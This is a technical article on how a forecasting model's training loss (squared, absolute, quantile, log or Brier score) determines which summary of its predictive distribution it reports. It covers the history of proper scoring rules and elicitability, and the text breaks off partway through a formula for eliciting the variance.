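# How the training loss decides which quantity a forecasting model reports

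## What a forecasting model is scored on

A forecasting model is a computer program that takes the information available at one moment and returns a statement about something still unknown, such as tomorrow's rainfall or the result of an election. Weather services and businesses have used such programs for decades, and researchers now also train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to forecast. Nearly all forecasting models are trained in the same way. The model makes a forecast, and once the outcome is known, a formula computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. An algorithm then adjusts the model to improve the score. The choice of formula determines which quantity the model learns to report.

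Some vocabulary first. The *outcome* is what happens. The *predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to all possible outcomes, given what it knows. The *report* is what the forecaster hands over: sometimes the whole distribution, more often a single number. A *loss* is a number computed from the report and the outcome, and smaller is better; with its sign reversed it becomes a *reward*. "Score" covers both. Nobody knows the loss before the outcome arrives, so a forecaster choosing a report has to go by the *expected loss*, an average over the possible outcomes in which each counts in proportion to its probability:

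expected loss of report x = sum over outcomes y of p(y) × loss(x, y)

Training uses past cases, and over enough of them the average loss comes close to the expected loss. A model that trains long enough on a loss therefore ends up reporting whatever minimizes the expected loss, which statisticians call the Bayes act. This requires enough data, a model flexible enough to represent the best report, and a training algorithm that actually minimizes the loss. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, point out that a weather forecasting system tuned on a score can improve its score by shifting towards the behaviour the score rewards, with no better information about the weather.

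### One distribution, four best reports

Suppose a model forecasts the length of a construction delay. Its predictive distribution gives probability 0.4 to 10 days, 0.3 to 20 days and 0.3 to 100 days. Which single number should it report?

The most probable value, the mode, is 10. The median is 20, because the cumulative probability is 0.4 at 10 and passes one half at 20. The mean is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. The 90% quantile, the smallest number with at least 90% of the probability at or below it, is 100. All four are correct summaries of the same distribution, and each is the best report under some common way of scoring.

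The quantile loss at 0.9 is absolute error weighted by direction. It adds 0.9 for each day by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each day by which it is too high. The reward for exact hits is 1 if the forecast is exactly right and 0 otherwise. As an example of how the entries in the table below are calculated, a report of 40 misses the three outcomes by 30, 20 and 60, so its expected squared error is 0.4 × 900 + 0.3 × 400 + 0.3 × 3,600 = 1,560.

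| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected quantile loss at 0.9 | Expected reward for an exact hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,460 | 30 | 27 | **0.4** |
| 20 | 1,960 | **28** | 22 | 0.3 |
| 40 | **1,560** | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| 100 | 5,160 | 60 | **6** | 0.3 |

No number outside the table scores better in any column. So four models with identical information about the delay, each trained on one of these four scores, would report 10, 20, 40 and 100. Their answers differ only because they were trained on different scores, though someone comparing the answers might think the models disagree about the building site.

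### Hedged reports and misreports

A delay of 40 days is impossible under the model's own distribution. The model reports it because this value, which lies between the possible outcomes, minimises expected squared error. *Expectations vs. Realities* (2026) describes the same effect in time series forecasting, where forecasts that minimise squared error can look too smooth and unlike any typical future, particularly at long horizons. A model that drew its report at random from the distribution would report only 10, 20 or 100, in the right proportions, but its expected squared error would be 3,120, twice that of reporting 40.

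Such an in-between number is a *hedged report*, and it can be honest. If someone asked for the mean, 40 is the true answer. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the forecaster's belief about the quantity asked for (for a model, "belief" is shorthand for its predictive distribution), so the number alone does not show whether a report is a misreport. If someone had asked for the median but trained the model on squared error, the model would still answer 40, which would be a misreport because its median is 20.

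Meteorologists have long used "hedging" for what this report calls a misreport, and the word has caused confusion. In *Playing the score*, the statistician Ian Jolliffe compares its everyday sense, covering several possibilities to limit a loss, with Allan Murphy's 1978 definition, by which hedging occurs "whenever a forecaster's judgement and forecast differ". Murphy's definition is hard to apply to single-number forecasts, because a forecaster whose judgement is a whole distribution always leaves some of it out when reporting one number. Jolliffe observes that this makes the forecast more definite than the belief behind it, which is the reverse of hedging in the everyday sense.

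One solution is to tell the forecaster in advance which summary to report, an instruction that Taggart and Loveday call a directive, and to choose a loss that the summary minimises. Without either, comparisons between forecasters can mislead. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knew the process generating the prices reported the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Because the median minimises expected absolute error, the statistician could have reduced hers to 0.86 by reporting the median, which in this simulation is 0.455 times the mean.

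A loss that matches the question makes the model report the quantity asked for, but a single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. A reader who sees "40" cannot tell whether the model puts nearly all its probability near 40 or gives a 30% chance to a delay of 100. To show the difference, the model has to report more of its distribution. It could report several quantiles, or all its probabilities under a *strictly proper* score, whose expected value is best only when the reported probabilities equal the forecaster's own.

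### How training finds the best report

In supervised learning, the programmer supplies past cases with known outcomes, and the model computes a report for each. Because the loss changes smoothly with the report almost everywhere, calculus shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this many times. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe the aim as finding the predictor with the lowest average loss in a class of possible predictors. With yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, this is the predictor in the class closest to the true probabilities, even though the data record only whether each event happened. Without the true probabilities, a large remaining loss is hard to interpret, because the event may be random or may follow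 a pattern too complicated for the class.

A language model that reasons before it forecasts needs a different training method, because it writes its forecast as text, choosing each word or digit at random, and gradients of the loss can't pass back through those random choices. Reinforcement learning instead compares sampled responses. The model, called the policy, produces several responses, or *rollouts*, each with its reasoning and final forecast, and a program computes a reward for each one once the outcome is known. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert reduces the update, the *policy gradient*, to the product of the direction in parameter space that makes a response more likely and a number for how good the response was. For that number, most algorithms use the *advantage*, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward.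 The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a model that searches an archive of news articles ending at the forecast date, reads, reasons and reports a probability for each possible answer to a question. The reward is the negative of the Brier score, minus a penalty for malformed output. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of all the rollouts on the same question and date.

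The building delay shows how this can arrive at the mean. Let four rollouts report 10, 20, 40 and 100, with minus the squared error as the reward and the group mean as the baseline. Their advantages depend on how long the delay turns out to be:

| Report | Advantage if the delay is 10 | if it is 20 | if it is 100 | Average, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,275 | 1,625 | −3,575 | 325 |
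| 20 | 2,175 | 1,725 | −1,875 | 825 |
| 40 | 1,375 | 1,325 | 925 | **1,225** |
| 100 | −5,825 | −4,675 | 4,525 | −2,375 |

The report of 40 doesn't get the highest score for any outcome, but it has the highest average score. Each delay happens only once, so training has to average over many questions that look alike to the model. Repeating one question with its one outcome would teach the model that outcome rather than the mean. The method can also reinforce only the reports it samples, so if no rollout gives 40, no update can directly favour it.

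The best report is the one with the highest average reward, so small choices in the reward matter more than they appear to. *Fine-tuning Timeseries Predictors Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the reward in general as minus an absolute or squared error, with optional further penalties. Its experiments, however, used 2 × exp(−mean squared error) − 1, which stays between −1 and 1. For any single outcome, this reward ranks reports exactly as squared error does. Averaged over outcomes, it can favor a different report, because the exponential treats all large errors as about equally bad. Applied to the delay in days, it behaves almost exactly like the reward for exact hits, and the best report drops from 40 to 10. The size of this effect depends on the units, and it would be slight on data scaled so that errors stay well below 1.

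Scoring by relative error also changes which forecast scores best. *STReasoner* (2026) rewards a language model's numerical forecasts with 1 minus the error as a fraction of the true value, with a minimum of zero. Leaving aside a small bonus for a forecast of the right length, a report of 10 days would score 0.58 on average under that rule, and a report of 40 only 0.12. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) has a language model predict how fast GPU code will run. It rewards the model for naming the correct speed range and adds rewards, including a Brier term, for the probabilities across all the ranges. On its own, the reward for the correct range favours naming the most probable range, even if it is only slightly more probable than the next.

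### Calibration

A loss scores each report separately, whereas *calibration* is a property of a long record, in which the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) uses the example of rain, which should fall on 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gave it a 30% chance. Gopalan and Hu's formal definition requires the same match at every probability the forecaster states. Philip Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives a version for forecasts of a number, in which ranges that a forecaster considers 75% likely to contain the true value should contain it 75% of the time.

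Calibrated probabilities are useful because other people can act on them. In Gopalan and Hu's example, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for going without one on a wet day. Carrying the umbrella minimizes the expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. Someone who has only the forecast can safely apply this rule to any calibrated forecaster's probabilities, even if the forecaster knows much less about the weather than it is possible to know.

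Calibration alone doesn't determine how useful forecasts are. Suppose 30 out of 100 days are wet. Forecaster A gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Forecaster B gives 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B is plainly more useful. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls the quality that A lacks sharpness or refinement, meaning how much information the forecasts carry, and notes that more informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.

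The Brier score depends on both qualities. Averaged over the 100 days, it is 0.21 for A and 0.15 for B. A third forecaster, C, separates the days just as B does but exaggerates, saying 90% and 0%. C scores 0.192, which is B's 0.15 plus 0.042 for poor calibration, so C still beats A despite A's perfect calibration. Perfect calibration also doesn't show that a forecaster is honest. If A could tell the two kinds of day apart as well as B but still said 30% every day, every forecast would be a misreport, and A would still be perfectly calibrated.

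## 1950 to 1971: scores that reward an honest probability

The Brier score is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau who wanted to grade forecasts without tempting forecasters to change them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) observed that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the grade than to analyze the weather. A forecaster could ignore the grading system, or he could try to improve his grade by "hedging" or "playing the system", and so forecast "something other than what he thinks will occur". Brier thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to design a system that never had this bad influence, except when forecasts were stated as probabilities.

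His score works for any set of mutually exclusive classes, such as rain and no rain. On each occasion, the grader compares the probability stated for each class with 1 if that class occurred and 0 if it didn't, squares the differences and adds them up. The score is the average of these sums over all occasions. Rain and no rain contribute the same squared difference, so a yes-or-no forecast scores between 0 and 2, twice what it would score if the grader counted only one class.

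In Brier's example, it rains on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scores 0.19, where lower is better. Someone who couldn't tell the occasions apart, and so had to give the same forecast every time, would do best by giving rain a 30% chance, which scores 0.42. A 20% chance scores 0.44, and a flat "no rain" scores 0.60. Without skill, it is therefore better to state the usual frequency than the usual outcome. A forecaster with some skill gains nothing by overstating it, and Brier wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the system with only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". Forecasters did overstate their skill in a record of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, where rain followed only half of those that gave it a chance of 80% or more.

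Brier's formal result covers only a forecaster who repeats one probability. The general case takes a few lines of algebra.

### The mean and the median of a yes-or-no event

Code the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let q be the forecaster's probability for the event and x the probability in the report. The squared error is (1 − x)² with probability q and x² with probability 1 − q, so

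expected squared error = q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = (x − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the report. The term (x − q)² is zero at x = q and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by reporting q, whatever q is. Squared error is therefore strictly proper, and reporting x instead of q raises the expected squared error by (x − q)².

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Reversing its sign turns it into a loss, −ln x if the event happens and −ln(1 − x) if it doesn't. The expected loss is −q ln x − (1 − q) ln(1 − x), and its slope with respect to x is (x − q) / (x(1 − x)). The slope is negative when the report x is below q and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest only at x = q, which makes the log score strictly proper too.

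Absolute error looks just as reasonable, but it fails:

expected absolute error = q(1 − x) + (1 − q)x = q + (1 − 2q)x

This is a straight line in x, so its lowest point lies at one end. If q is below one half, the best report is 0, and if q is above one half, the best report is 1. At exactly one half every report does equally well. For a forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance, the expected losses are:

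| Reported chance of rain | Squared error | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under absolute error, the honest forecaster can cut the expected loss from 0.42 to 0.30 by declaring rain impossible.

In the construction delay example, squared error led to the mean and absolute error to the median. The same is true for an outcome that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its mean is q, and its median is 0 when q is below one half and 1 when q is above. So a model trained on absolute error reports a correct summary of its distribution, but the median shows only which side of one half q is on. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) therefore treats absolute error as a loss for naming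 the more likely class.

They also show that among all powers of the absolute difference between report and outcome, only the square is proper. With the cube, a forecaster who believes 20% does best to report 33%. With a power of 1.5, the best report is about 6%. These losses are harder to recognize as improper than absolute error, because the reports still look like ordinary probabilities.

A score that counts errors, treating any report above one half as a "yes", is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% can't improve their expected score by reporting something else, but they would score the same by reporting 51% or 99%.

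### Paying for advice

In his 1952 paper *Rational Decisions*, the British statistician I. J. Good considered how to reward consultants who estimate probabilities. He proposed basing the reward on the logarithm of the probability that the consultant had given to the outcome that occurred. Good later compared this to a time-guessing game with logarithms that he had invented at thirteen. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace both the log score and the general idea of propriety back at least to Good's paper, though the word "proper" apparently came from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

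The logarithm is essential here. If the client paid in proportion to the probability itself, a consultant who gave 70% to what happened would earn 70. That payment equals 100 × (1 − absolute error), so the consultant would expect to earn the most by saying 0 or 100%. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy posed a harder version of the problem, which he later recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy, 1981). A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he stated and the weather that followed. The payment has to make the weatherman reveal his actual probabilities, and it should also make him take the measurements the client would have chosen to take at the same cost. McCarthy's solution amounted to selling the weatherman the client's business,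 together with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any measurements. McCarthy added that someone named Gleason had found an error affecting the case of only two kinds of weather, and that he himself had lost interest and never worked out what was wrong.

A forecaster who is paid whatever the client earns can't expect to gain by misreporting. Suppose a concert organizer can use an outdoor stage, which earns 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains, or a hall, which earns 6 either way. The outdoor stage is the better choice if the chance of rain is below 40%. The organizer follows the forecast and pays the forecaster whatever the concert earns. A misreport then either leaves the choice of venue unchanged or switches it to the one the forecaster expects to earn less. This payment is therefore a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, because a forecaster who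 believes the chance of rain is 10% loses nothing by reporting 30%.

The honest forecaster's expected pay falls in a straight line from 10 when the chance of rain is zero to 6 when it is 40%, and stays at 6 for higher chances. The graph of expected pay against the chance of rain is therefore convex, meaning it never bends downwards. Every proper score has a convex graph.

### Savage's convex curve

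The statistician Leonard Savage made this the center of his *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations*, which shows that a score is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function. The paper appeared in December 1971, a month after his death, and grew out of at least ten years of discussion with the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, according to *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (Sono, 2006), a Japanese commentary on its final part.

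For a yes-or-no event, with scores written as rewards, the recipe is short. Take any convex function G on the probabilities from 0 to 1, let G′(x) be its slope at x, and pay the forecaster

G(x) + (1 − x)G′(x) if the event happens

G(x) − xG′(x) if it doesn't

The payments are the heights, at 1 and at 0, of the tangent to the curve at the reported probability x. The forecaster's expected reward is the height of the same tangent at q, which is G(x) + (q − x)G′(x). A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so no report can earn more than G(q) on average, and the honest report, x = q, earns exactly that. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report earns less, so the score is strictly proper.

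The argument also works in reverse. Under any scoring rule, the expected reward of a fixed report is a straight line in q. If a forecaster chooses the best report at each q, the expected reward is the maximum of these lines, which is always convex. Under a proper score, the honest report achieves this maximum, so its expected reward is a convex function of q.

The curve G(x) = −x(1 − x) produces minus the squared error. Its tangent at x = 0.1 has the value −0.25 at x = 0.3, where the curve has the value −0.21. A forecaster who believes 30% but says 10% loses the difference, 0.04, as in the table. The curve x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) produces the log score. Other strictly convex curves give other strictly proper scores, so there are infinitely many. One of them, the spherical score, makes the linear score strictly proper by dividing the probability of what happened by the square root of the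 sum of the squared probabilities.

McCarthy stated a version of the theorem in 1956 without a proof, Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler proved one in 1971, and Savage described his own formula as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that also allows rewards of minus infinity. They write scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most later work writes them as losses, which turns the curve upside down.

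### A proper score as a mixture of decisions

The same mathematics also describes decisions like the one in the discussion of calibration, where an umbrella was worth carrying once the chance of rain reached 0.1. Suppose someone acts when the reported probability exceeds a threshold c. They lose c if they act and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − c if they don't act and it does. Acting is then the better choice exactly when the true probability exceeds c.

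A loss built on one threshold takes almost no notice of the report, since it registers only whether x lies above or below c. Now imagine many users of the same forecast, each with a different threshold, and add up their costs, giving the users at threshold c a weight w(c):

loss if the event happens = sum of (1 − c) × w(c) over all thresholds above x

loss if it doesn't = sum of c × w(c) over all thresholds below x

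Strictly, these sums are integrals. A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − x)² and x², the squared error. The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives −ln x and −ln(1 − x), the log loss. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published an early version of this form in 1966. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event can be written this way. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, carries some weight. The weight is also the second derivative of Savage's curve, a measure of how sharply the curve bends. The concert organizer's curve bends only at 0.4 because the organizer has only one decision to make.

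In this form, if the forecaster believes q but reports x, users with thresholds between q and x make the wrong decision and everyone else is unaffected. A wrong decision at threshold c causes an average loss of |q − c|, and the weighted sum of these losses is the total loss from the misreport.

The weights also show how the two main scores differ. Squared error weights all thresholds equally. The log loss has weight 4 at a threshold of one half, about 11 at 0.1 and about 101 at 0.01, so it gives far more weight to users who care about small probabilities or near-certainties. Buja and colleagues found that the exponential loss in boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, puts even more weight on the extremes. They suspected that boosting works well despite its loss.

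If a model can represent the true probabilities, they minimize every strictly proper loss, whatever its weights. The weights matter when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, because the loss then determines where it will be wrong. Buja and colleagues warn that training a linear model on the log loss may put so much emphasis on both extremes that the model classifies poorly at both. They suggest concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters to the user. They use the family of weights c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1), which gives the log loss when α and β are both 0 and squared error, up to a constant factor, when both are 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 3 centers the weight on 0.25, which suits a user for whom a missed event is three times as bad as a false alarm. They expect flexible models to gain less from this tailoring.

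### The logarithm against the square

The two scores part company most visibly when a confident forecast fails. These are the losses for an event that doesn't happen:

| Stated probability | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.018 to its squared error and 2.3 to its log loss if the event doesn't happen. Each further 9 adds another 2.3 to the log loss, without limit. A writer at Decision Science News heard at Stanford that the decision scientist Ron Howard graded a multiple-choice exam by the logarithm of the probability each student gave to the correct answer. A student who gave a correct answer zero probability would have scored minus infinity on the exam, however good their other answers were.

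Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.02 and the reported probability is 0.01. This error adds 0.0001 to the expected squared error, the same as reporting 0.51 when the true probability is 0.50. But it adds 0.0039 to the expected log loss, about twenty times as much as the error near one half. When a model is trained on a mixture of questions, log loss therefore gives much more weight to accuracy about rare events than squared error does.

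The log loss penalizes the error more heavily, but it also varies more from case to case, so the error doesn't show up much sooner in a record of forecasts. Events this rare supply little evidence under any score. It takes about 3,100 forecasts under squared error, and about 2,500 under the log loss, for the average difference in loss between reports of 0.01 and 0.02 to reach twice its standard error.

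The two scores also differ when there are three or more possible outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, a property known as locality, while Brier's original score also depends on how the forecaster divided the rest. Suppose candidate A wins an election. One forecaster had given A, B and C chances of 60%, 40% and 0, and another had given them 58%, 21% and 21%. The log score ranks the first forecaster higher for giving A 60%. Brier's score, where lower is better, ranks the second higher, by 0.26 to 0.32, because it penalizes the first for concentrating 40% on B. Under both scores, forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, but the scores can rank the same two forecasters differently once the outcome is known.

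The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they assign to the truth. He proved that, under regularity conditions, the log score is the only proper score with this property, apart from rescaling and an added term that the forecaster can't influence. Gneiting and Raftery consider the premise debatable. They note that atmospheric scientists have wanted credit for near misses when the outcomes have an order, which Brier's score doesn't give either.

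There are other arguments for the log score. The log scores for a series of events add up to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster assigned to the whole record, so choosing a model by its total log score is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a statistical model. Another argument comes from gambling. If a gambler repeatedly divides all his money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities he assigns them, his money grows or shrinks according to his log score. If he puts nothing on an outcome and it happens, he loses everything, which on this view justifies the infinite penalty for giving that outcome zero probability.

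Brier's defenders can answer that people and programs sometimes write 0 when they mean "very unlikely", and that one such slip shouldn't outweigh a thousand good forecasts. His score is bounded, and its equal weighting of thresholds suits a forecaster who doesn't know what decisions users face. It is also symmetric, so saying 0.01 when the true probability is 0.02 adds the same expected penalty as saying 0.02 when it is 0.01. The log loss adds 0.0039 in the first case and 0.0031 in the second. Savage showed that for yes-or-no events only scores based on the squared difference have this symmetry, and the economist Reinhard Selten later derived the quadratic score from a set of axioms. The better choice depends on how much harm a false "impossible" does, so the log score's severity is an advantage for warnings of rare disasters, while the bounded score is better suited to a noisy record of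 everyday questions.

A strictly proper score makes the honest probability the best report, but strict propriety does not determine how much a forecaster gains by giving it. In the passages that Sono quotes, Savage noted that larger payments make an expert think harder but also tempt him to report probabilities he does not believe, because losing a fortune would hurt him more than winning one would help. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments would be enough. He also knew that a score is calculated from the literal probabilities, so it can miss useful information in a forecast. His example was a "perfect fool", an expert who always gives a tiny probability to the event that happens and never to any other. This expert would score terribly, even though he would be as useful as an omniscient one to anyone who knew how to interpret his forecasts.

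Savage thought that serious cash incentives faced insurmountable difficulties for very small probabilities, and a calculation supports him. Suppose an expert believes a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance but reports 1 in a million. For this misreport to cost him one dollar on average, the stakes under the log score must be so high that he would owe nearly a million dollars if the disaster happened. Under squared error, he would owe about 12 billion dollars. Pooling many cases is only a partial remedy. Savage's example was the chance that a newly married Mrs. Smith would have quadruplets. He could estimate that the next million American births would include about two sets, and then check that figure against the births. But a real expert would take into account that Mrs. Smith was very young and herself a twin, and nobody could find enough similar mothers to test the expert's number.

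## 1978 to 2011: which summaries of a number a loss can draw out

A single probability describes a forecaster's whole distribution for a yes-or-no event, but for a quantity with many possible values, such as the length of a delay, a single number leaves out most of the distribution. Between 1978 and 2011, statisticians and economists worked out which single-number summaries a loss can draw out of a forecaster and which ones no loss can.

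### Finding the best report from the slope

The construction delay in the earlier example lasts 10 days with probability 0.4, 20 days with probability 0.3 and 100 days with probability 0.3. The best report x under a given loss is the point where the slope of the expected loss turns from negative to positive as x rises.

For squared error, let m be the mean of the outcomes y. Expanding the square gives

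expected squared error = x² − 2mx + (mean of y²)

The slope is 2x − 2m, which is negative when x is below the mean m and positive when it is above, so the best report is m, or 40 days. Reporting m leaves a loss equal to the variance, here 1,560, and any other report x adds (x − m)² to that. *Property elicitation on imprecise probabilities* (2025) calls the mean and the variance a "Bayes pair", meaning the best report and the loss it leaves.

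Under absolute error, raising the report by one day adds a day of error for every outcome below it and removes a day for every outcome above it:

slope = (probability below x) − (probability above x)

Between 10 and 20 days the slope is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the expected loss falls from 30 to 28. Between 20 and 100 days the slope is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the loss rises to 60. The loss is lowest at 20, the median, where neither side has more than half the probability. The distance to the outcomes on each side doesn't affect where this minimum lies. If the long delay lasted 1,000 days instead of 100, the median would still be 20, but the mean would rise to 310.

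The quantile loss sets different prices for the two kinds of error. For a level α between 0 and 1,

loss = α × (y − x) if the outcome y is at or above the report

loss = (1 − α) × (x − y) if the outcome is below the report

Between possible outcomes, the slope of the expected loss is (1 − α) × (probability below x) − α × (probability above x), which simplifies to (probability below x) − α. With α = 0.9, the slope is −0.5 between 10 and 20 days, −0.2 between 20 and 100, and +0.1 beyond 100, so the best report is 100 days, the 90% quantile. With α = 0.7, the slope is zero from 20 to 100, so all reports in that range do equally well, and each is a 70% quantile.

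Decision theorists had known this property since at least 1961. In 1978 the economists Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett built a statistical method on it, quantile regression, which fits a formula for a chosen quantile as least squares fits one for the mean. Machine learning researchers, who often call this loss the pinball loss, later trained neural networks on it. In 1987 Whitney Newey and James Powell applied the same unequal weights to squared errors. The best report is then an *expectile*, which depends on how far away the outcomes are as well as how probable they are. For the delay, the expectile at level 0.9 is about 82 days.

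### Consistent losses

The general theory grew out of the question of how to score a forecaster who has been told which quantity to report. In 1985 the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan argued that a forecaster told to report the mean should face a loss that the mean minimizes, and they called such a loss consistent for that directive. In the same year Kent Osband completed a doctoral thesis at Berkeley on incentives for better cost forecasts. He never published it, but much of the later theory builds on it. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008, and Gneiting combined this work in the paper that contains the simulation of the statistician and the pessimist.

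The following definitions are relative to a class of distributions that the forecaster might hold. A loss is *consistent* for a summary if, for every distribution in the class, no report has a lower expected loss than the summary. It is *strictly* consistent if every other report has a higher expected loss. A summary is *elicitable* if some loss is strictly consistent for it. The class matters because squared error, for example, is strictly consistent for the mean only if every distribution in the class has finite variance.

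A consistent loss also gives a proper score for whole distributions. The scorer asks for the distribution, calculates the summary from it and applies the loss to that number. Forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a distribution they don't believe, but the score is not strictly proper. Under squared error, if the honest distribution has a mean of 40, any other distribution with that mean earns the same score.

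### Many losses with the same target

Squared error is only one of the losses that lead to the mean. Savage's convex curves produce all the others, apart from some technical exceptions. Take any convex function φ and charge the forecaster the gap between the curve's height at the outcome and the height there of the tangent drawn at the report:

loss = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x) × (y − x)

Such a loss is a *Bregman loss*. Reporting x instead of the mean m raises the expected loss by φ(m) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(m − x). This is the gap at m between the convex curve φ and its tangent at x, so it is never negative. The curve φ(t) = t² gives squared error. Proper scores for yes-or-no events are also Bregman losses, because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

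Osband's approach shows why the only smooth losses that work for the mean are Bregman losses. Suppose the outcome y is either a or b, with probabilities p and 1 − p that make x the mean. Since x must be the best report, the slopes of the loss at x for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. By the definition of the mean, the differences x − a and x − b also average to zero with the same weights. Both averages can be zero only if the slope is the same multiple of x − y for both outcomes. Since a and b could be any two values, the slope of every smooth loss for the mean has the form h(x) × (x − y), and integrating it over x gives a Bregman loss.

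For squared error, h(x) is always 2. Economists who forecast price volatility often use a loss called QLIKE, y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, for which h(x) = 1/x². The best report for the delay is 40 days under both losses, but they rank the wrong reports differently. Under squared error, a report of 10 days has a lower average loss than a report of 100 (2,460 against 5,160). Under QLIKE, the report of 100 has the lower average loss (0.80 against 2.10), because QLIKE gives more weight to errors among small numbers. Two forecasters who both try to report the mean and get it wrong may therefore swap ranks when the scorer switches to a different loss for the mean.

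*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) traced such reversals to individual decisions, as the threshold form of a proper score does for yes-or-no events. Imagine an investor who can pay θ for an uncertain return y and invests whenever the forecast exceeds θ. If θ lies between the forecast and the outcome, the investor makes the wrong choice and loses |y − θ| compared with someone who knew the outcome. Every Bregman loss is a weighted sum of these losses over all values of θ, with h as the weight. The paper suggests plotting the average loss of two forecasts against θ. If one forecast does better at every θ, it also does better under every loss that is consistent for the mean.

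Quantiles have a large family of losses too. A *generalized piecewise linear loss* keeps the weights α and 1 − α but measures the distance between report and outcome on any increasing scale g, using |g(x) − g(y)| in place of |x − y|. Changing the scale doesn't change which outcomes lie below the report, so the same quantile remains the best report. For example, absolute error between logarithms still leads to the median, 20 days.

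A model trained on the squared error of the logarithms learns the mean logarithm, which converts back to 24.6 days instead of the mean of 40. Anyone who transforms the data before training on squared error and then reads the converted forecasts as means will underestimate the mean in cases like this one.

### Why no loss draws out the variance

Osband's thesis also contains a test that rules out many summaries. Suppose t is the best report for two different distributions, and a coin toss will decide which of them produces the outcome. The expected loss of any report is then the average of its expected losses under the two distributions. No report has a lower expected loss than t under either distribution, so none has a lower average, and t is still a best report. So if two distributions share the value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must share it too, which means the distributions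 with a given value form a convex set.

The variance fails this test. A delay certain to last 10 days has a variance of zero, and so does a delay certain to last 100 days. If a fair coin toss decides between the two, the variance is 45² = 2,025. Any loss that made zero the best report in both certain cases would also make it a best report for the coin toss, so no loss is strictly consistent for the variance.

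The same coin toss rules out the standard deviation, the width of an 80% interval and any other measure of spread that is zero for a certain outcome and positive for an uncertain one. If a forecaster reports only how uncertain it is, no loss can draw out an honest answer. The probability of the most likely outcome, a common meaning of "confidence", fails too, because it is 1 in both certain cases and one half for the coin toss. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) notes that this probability is much easier to draw out once the forecaster also names the outcome. The forecaster is then reporting the probability of a definite event.

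A second number also solves the problem for the variance. Ask for the mean of y and the mean of y², and add two squared errors:

loss = (x − y)² + (s − y²)²

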